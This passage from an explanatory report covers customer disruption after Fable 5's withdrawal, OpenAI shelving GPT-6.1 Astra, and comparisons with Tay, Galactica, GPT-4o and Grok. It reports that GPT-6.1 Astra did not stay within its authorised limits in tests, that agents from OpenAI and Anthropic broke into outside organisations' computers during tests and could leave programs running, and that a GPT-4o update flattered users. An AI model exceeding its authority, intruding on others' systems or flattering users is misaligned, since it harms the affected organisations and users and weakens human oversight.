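### What Fable 5's customers did meanwhile

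Some customers who lost access to Fable 5 had been using it through another company's product. GitHub (2026) added the model to Copilot, its programming assistant, on launch day, then suspended access throughout Copilot on 12 June and apologised. Other Claude models still worked there. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to earlier Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and considered this a significant step down for coding-heavy work.

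Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* described similar changes in India. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a healthcare AI research group at Ashoka University, had planned to evaluate Fable 5 on his team's medical tests. "Everything stopped," he said, and the team returned to Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, who runs a legal technology company, worried that American competitors would get the model back first.

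Switching models takes more than changing a setting. National Law Review advised companies to find every internal tool that might call Fable 5, including software that automatically adopts the newest model, and to check whether their own rules and their promises to customers allowed the replacement. If a company uses a model for 20 automated tasks and needs two working days to check each one with a replacement, two employees would need four working weeks, longer than the suspension lasted.

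Most customers hadn't had time to become that dependent. Akshat Jain, the founder of a property technology company, called it "a blessing in disguise" that the ban came after only three days. After a month, he said, people would have built workflows, assembled teams and assigned budgets around the model. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so the disruption was limited mainly because the model was available so briefly.

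The suspension also made some customers want models that nobody could take away. Grover said his team would consider moving more work to open models, which a company can run itself, as people still can with Galactica. Businesses' interest in a reliable supplier conflicts with the public's interest in having a dangerous model withdrawn. Aditya Verma, a co-founder of the astrology company Astroyogi, considered open models only a partial solution because the best proprietary ones were still ahead in several areas. His company sends different tasks to different providers, so it can lose one without stopping work.

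The suspension stopped people from using Fable 5, but they still had the code they had already obtained from it. Anthropic kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, which might have helped it find misuse from those three days.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI avoided having to withdraw a public model by not releasing it. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

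No public customers had built anything on the model, so none had to move their work. Most of the harm fell on OpenAI, whose income was delayed and which may have lost ground to competitors. Customers waiting for the model didn't get the improvement they had expected, but they could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

The decision fits a promise OpenAI made after releasing a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. In its account of that release, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to measure and other results looked good. The earlier mistake may not have led to the later decision, since a model that exceeds its authority is also a more serious problem than one that flatters.

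Outsiders can check less when a company withholds a model. Visitors could show what was wrong with Galactica because they had used it. The public has no such examples from GPT-6.1 Astra, so it must rely on OpenAI's tests.

### Agents and lasting effects

A model that has not been released to the public can still cause harm if it can act during testing. An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites, instead of only answering in text. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computers during tests.

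OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts Galactica's weights, and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

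Switching off an AI agent stops it from acting further but does not undo what it has already done. Any private data it copied may still exist elsewhere, and programs it started on other computers may keep running. If it changed files, someone has to find and reverse the changes.

Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets because it controlled the account. An agent's developer usually doesn't control the computers its agent has entered, so the affected organisation must do much of the repair. The organisation also has to find out what happened before it can trust its systems again. That can take far longer than stopping the agent, even if the developer hands over complete records.

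### How the cases compare

The table shows which of the conditions that made Tay and Galactica easy to close also applied in each later case, and whether users could switch to another version or model. Having that option limited the disruption in several cases.

| System | Paying customers | Services built on it | Public use before withdrawal | Alternative from the same developer | Could act on other computers |
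|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | No | None known | 16 hours | No | No |
| Galactica demo, 2022 | No | None known | Two days | No | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | None known | About three days | Previous version | No |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retired 2026 | Yes | Yes, but developers kept access | About 21 months | GPT-5.2 | No |
| Grok's public replies, July 2025 | Yes | None known | 16 hours with the fault | Private chat | No |
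| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Three days | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None yet | None known | None | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Agents in tests, 2026 | No | None known | None, in tests | Irrelevant | Yes |

The chatbots Tay and Grok both posted abuse on the same social network, and hostile text from users probably contributed in both cases. Their withdrawals were less alike, because xAI could pause one part of an established product and soon bring it back.

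The GPT-4o update misled people in a similar way to Galactica. Both were most dangerous to users who trusted a pleasing or authoritative-sounding answer, and neither developer's tests had measured that danger. But Meta had no sound version of Galactica to restore, so OpenAI's quick rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 doesn't show that Meta could have repaired its demo as quickly.

Fable 5 and Galactica were both public for only a few days, but they otherwise have little in common. A government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a disputed security risk, while Meta closed the Galactica demo amid criticism of errors that anyone could see. The retirement of GPT-4o is even less comparable, since OpenAI was replacing a model that people had used for nearly two years.

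The agents in tests met almost all the conditions that made Tay easy to switch off. They had no paying customers, and no outside service depended on them. But unlike Tay, they could act, and that was enough for them to cause damage at other organisations that their developers could not undo by stopping them, which had not happened with Tay or Galactica.
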